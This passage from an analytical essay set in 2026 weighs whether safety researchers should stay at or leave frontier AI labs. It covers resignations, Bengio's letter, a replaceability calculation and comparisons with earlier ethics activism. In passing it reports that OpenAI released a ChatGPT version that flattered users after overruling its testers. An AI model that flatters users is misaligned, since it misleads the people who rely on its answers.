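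Two senior colleagues backed him in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he added that the company was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for making a superintelligence do what people want, though he considered the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that concern was greater among more senior employees. He attributed the companies' decision to keep building to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

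Associated Press reporter Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, so Hubinger's post is the closest thing to an early reply from inside Anthropic. In it, Hubinger concedes most of the charge.

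### Benton, Robinson and Bengio's letter

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August and was about to join METR, the independent organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety, and that outsiders can't see what happens inside the labs, so a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He wants labs to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check their safety measures.

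David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and gave his reasons in *The Atlantic* on October 3. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" but that the consequences of its errors were growing along with the technology. He wants labs to run like nuclear plants or airlines, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he doesn't think new rules alone will be enough.

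OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A better answer was that OpenAI had cancelled the launch of a new version of its Astra model that same week because the model failed the company's own safety tests.

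Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio went further than any of them by asking people who put safety first to leave the companies. His open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He said that he was not judging those who stayed and that they had real reasons to, but he rejected the two main justifications for the race, that China must not win it and that each company is the only one that will behave well.

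### The case for staying

Benton's complaint that outsiders can't see inside the labs is also a reason to work at one. Bengio grants that lab employees have far more information and resources than the public. A contributor to a 2024 forum discussion, *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?*, argued that some safety researchers should accept even a ceremonial role to keep access to what is happening. Hubinger's post shows the value of that access, because an outsider might have guessed that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, but only someone in his position could say so credibly.

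Insiders can also affect what a company releases. OpenAI's staff tested Astra, found it unsafe, and got the company to accept the result. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had overruled its expert testers and released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users.

Employees have had some influence on policy too. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI said its positions depended mainly on what it was seeing in its own technology. Executives were also responding to a growing political backlash, so the staff probably deserve only some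 of the credit.

The last argument is that a less careful person would take the job. Benton says many safety researchers he knows feel trapped because they believe someone with fewer scruples will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

### The case for leaving

Bengio mainly objects that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Some of it serves that goal, as training on human ratings did. Better monitoring makes another attack like the one on Hugging Face less likely, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to resume the training it had paused. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns new recruits that refusing to work directly on capabilities won't keep their work from serving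 the goal of shipping the next model, since the labs mostly work on making models more capable.

A lab can also promise more safety research than it delivers. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of its computing power but gave it about 1% to 2%, partly on the oldest hardware, according to a *New Yorker* investigation that Tech Brew summarises.

Insiders may also be unable to judge their own situation. Bengio admits that for years he played down warnings about AI because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. Lab employees have the same reason to deceive themselves, as well as a financial one, since Anthropic was preparing for a stock-market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Drake Thomas, who works on safety there, wrote that he would burn his shares for a 1% better chance of surviving AI. He may well mean it, but his actual decision is whether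 his work is doing enough good to justify another year, and money and friendships can easily bias such a vague judgment.

Pressure from the employer can have a similar effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish research about the risks of AGI.

A respected safety researcher also makes the company look more careful. Anthropic's claim to be the responsible lab is easier to believe when people like Hubinger work there, and this may help it attract staff, customers and sympathetic regulators. The company has earned that reputation if its safety team can stop a dangerous launch, but otherwise the researcher is helping to advertise a protection that doesn't exist.

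Bengio also has an interest in the matter, because he is recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He writes in his letter that it lacks time and "people like you". Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero has no shareholders, which removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI had none at first either, and Anthropic's founders also left a lab they distrusted to build AI more safely.

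### A worked example of replaceability

Suppose a safety researcher's work lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 10 in a million, and a successor would achieve 80% as much. The researcher also helps the lab move faster, which raises the chance by either 4 or 12 in a million, and a successor would add just as much speed. (All these numbers are invented.) The benefit of staying, compared with leaving and doing nothing useful elsewhere, is

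*s*(1 − *qc*) − *a*(1 − *q*)

where *s* is the risk the researcher removes, *a* is the risk they add through speed, *q* is the chance that the lab replaces them, and *c* is how good the successor's safety work is compared with theirs. A negative result means that the researcher makes the world safer by leaving.

| Chance of being replaced | Benefit of staying if speed adds 4 | Benefit of staying if speed adds 12 |
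|---|---|---|
| 0% | +6 | −2 |
| 50% | +4 | 0 |
| 90% | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| 100% | +2 | +2 |

If the lab would leave the post empty, the choice depends on whether the researcher removes more risk than they add. If the lab is certain to fill the post, the added speed makes no difference, because the successor would add it anyway. The researcher then reduces risk only by the 2 in a million that comes from doing better safety work than the successor.

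So "someone else would do it" is a weaker reason to stay than it sounds. It excuses the harm a researcher does, but it also means that most of the good would happen without them. Now suppose the researcher could take a job like Benton's at METR and lower the risk by 3 in a million there. Leaving would then be better everywhere except in the top two rows of the middle column. For someone the lab can easily replace, the decision depends on how useful the outside job is, and hardly at all on how much they speed up the lab. (METR might have hired someone else too, so the 3 should count only what the researcher adds beyond the next candidate.)

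Coxon's decision was easier than Benton's. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so *s* was close to zero, and when *s* is zero, staying is never the better choice under the formula. The best argument for keeping such a job is the influence it gives over colleagues and managers, and he used some of that influence by leaving publicly.

The calculation also changes when people leave together. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, another forum post, compares leaving to a protest, which works better when more people turn up. A lab can replace one researcher quickly, but Curi notes that the best ones are in extremely short supply, so it would struggle to replace fifty at once. A mass departure therefore moves everyone towards the top of the table, where the balance between safety and speed matters most. Bengio's letter therefore makes more sense as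 an appeal to a group than as advice to one person. But addressing it to people who "prioritize safety" is dangerous if they remove more risk than they add, because if they all leave, the lab keeps its speed and loses many of the people most likely to object to a launch.

### What the ethics tradition's routes achieved

AI ethics researchers and their allies had been trying to change technology companies from inside and outside for years before 2026. The table gives a prominent example of each.

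| Route | What changed | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal team:** Google's Ethical AI group | Gmail stopped guessing "he" for engineers, and Google offered only limited face recognition | Both of the team's leaders lost their jobs |
| **Staff protest:** Project Maven, 2018 | Google gave up the contract and ruled out weapons work until 2025 | About a dozen employees resigned |
| **Union:** American screenwriters, 2023 | Studios accepted limits on using AI to write scripts | 148 days on strike |
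| **Independent institutes:** AI Now and DAIR | The EU's AI Act covered general-purpose models, as they had urged | Smaller budgets and no inside access |
| **Lawsuit:** authors against Anthropic | Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books | About a year of litigation |

The internal team had influence only while its work did not involve Google's main business. The Maven protest was quicker and took fewer resources, but its effects did not last. The institutes' effect is the hardest to establish, because others also lobbied the EU and legislators had their own reasons to act.

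Screenwriters had bargaining power because they could stop production. Google employees formed a union a month after Timnit Gebru's exit, but it has never had the right to negotiate for the whole workforce. The Kenyan content moderators who voted to form a union are much easier to replace than screenwriters.

Unlike the other routes, a lawsuit can force a company to pay, but writers won less than the sum suggests. The judge had already ruled that training a model on books the company had lawfully bought was fair use, so the settlement paid for past piracy and gave writers no say over future training.

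Compared with this record, staff pressure at OpenAI in 2026 was fairly successful. In a few months it helped stop a large political donation and change the company's position on two state bills. Alex Turner's attempt to change Google's Pentagon contract failed, however. Those involved also took a risk. OpenAI fired three employees around the same time for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and Curi treats the firings as a sign that the company will tolerate only limited dissent.

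The resignations got attention but had little visible effect. After Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, but he already supported a pause. Sam Altman and Elon Musk accepted Dario Amodei's proposal to place independent watchdogs inside the companies, though the summer's hacking incidents were reason enough for that. Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do. Coxon later suggested that people push for more openness from AI companies, and said that he had "no idea" what he would do next. Benton's exit had a clearer purpose and was probably a smaller sacrifice, since he had another job waiting.

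The 2026 researchers owed much of their influence to being hard to replace, an advantage that the workers who labelled abusive text in Nairobi never had. The researchers may soon lose it. AI employees told CNN, in comments that Slashdot quotes, that their bargaining power will shrink as models learn to do their jobs. If they are right, anyone staying at a lab to have influence later should probably use the influence they have now.

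### The same conclusion for different reasons

By October 2026, some safety researchers sounded a lot like the critics who had left Google. Benton wanted independent inspection, and Marks blamed commercial pressure. Bengio wrote that shareholders and the profit motive constrain the labs' chief executives. J. Nathan Matias, who studies technology's effects on society, responded to Robinson's exit by writing that when someone like Robinson decides a problem is "too endemic to solve from the inside", people need to act (Matias, 2026).

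Robinson's complaint is the easiest for both traditions to accept, because it concerns how a company works and doesn't depend on what goals its models have. Heidy Khlaaf, the former nuclear auditor, had criticised OpenAI on similar grounds after the Hugging Face attack. On running dangerous technology safely, Robinson wrote that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," and he could have meant people like Khlaaf.

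The others reached the critics' conclusion for different reasons. Gebru, who doesn't believe that superintelligence is coming, lost her job in a dispute over research on existing harms. Coxon left because he thinks superintelligence is coming soon. When someone asked him whether mass unemployment was a more pressing threat, he answered that it would be "a brief preliminary to deadly superintelligence". To an ethics researcher, this would be a clear example of future catastrophe pushing a present concern aside, although Coxon's answer would be reasonable if his forecast were right.

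If a public body took over the labs and paid every worker fairly but kept training at the same speed, Coxon would still object, though much of the ethics tradition's objection would disappear. Coxon could go back to work if somebody proved that a superintelligence would always obey its owner, but Gebru would still care who the owner was.

Bengio and Gebru also disagree about what to build instead. Bengio wants billions of dollars for a safer kind of powerful AI, whereas Gebru prefers small organisations that make tools for particular communities. She might see Bengio's LawZero as one more attempt to put the right people in charge of a kind of AI that nobody needs.

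Not everyone who left the labs in 2026 did so over superintelligence. At least four senior people quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week in February, for varying reasons, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, who had led the 2023 study of sycophancy at Anthropic. He warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril".

### Doubts about the calls to slow down

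By then, the companies' own leaders were asking for a slowdown. In June, Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, urged an industry-wide pause (Nolan, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 staff at the top AI firms asked the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab could responsibly keep scaling up at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

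Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, doesn't believe it. He cites the labs' military contracts and an *American Prospect* report that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He also finds Coxon's evidence thin, since Coxon had apparently been at Anthropic for only a few months and offered few details about what he saw there. That is a fair criticism of Coxon's account of Anthropic's inner workings, but it matters less for Coxon's main claim, because Hubinger and Marks, who know the company much better, confirmed that its staff fear extinction.

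Nolan reports that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28, only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. That fact supports Shultz's position more. Bengio likewise thinks the chief executives have not acted as if they believe they have a choice.

Training a new model while asking for a pause isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a sincere executive caught in the two-firm race would ask for a joint slowdown and keep training until one was in place. Benton points out that companies could also face antitrust claims if they agreed among themselves to slow down. President Trump, who could help remove that legal obstacle, has called the warnings about AI a "hoax".

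Telling a sincere call from a convenient one therefore requires looking at what the companies do. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the investor Azeem Azhar proposed checking whether Anthropic's prospectus for investors mentions the risk of extinction. Lawyers list every danger they can think of in such documents, so mentioning extinction would prove little, but omitting it would be hard to explain.

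A stricter test is whether a company supports rules that would bind both it and its rivals, since a firm trapped in a race should want such rules. OpenAI supported California's auditing bill, though only at the last moment. Anthropic's leaked draft bill looks worse, because it would have made it very hard for the government to block a model.
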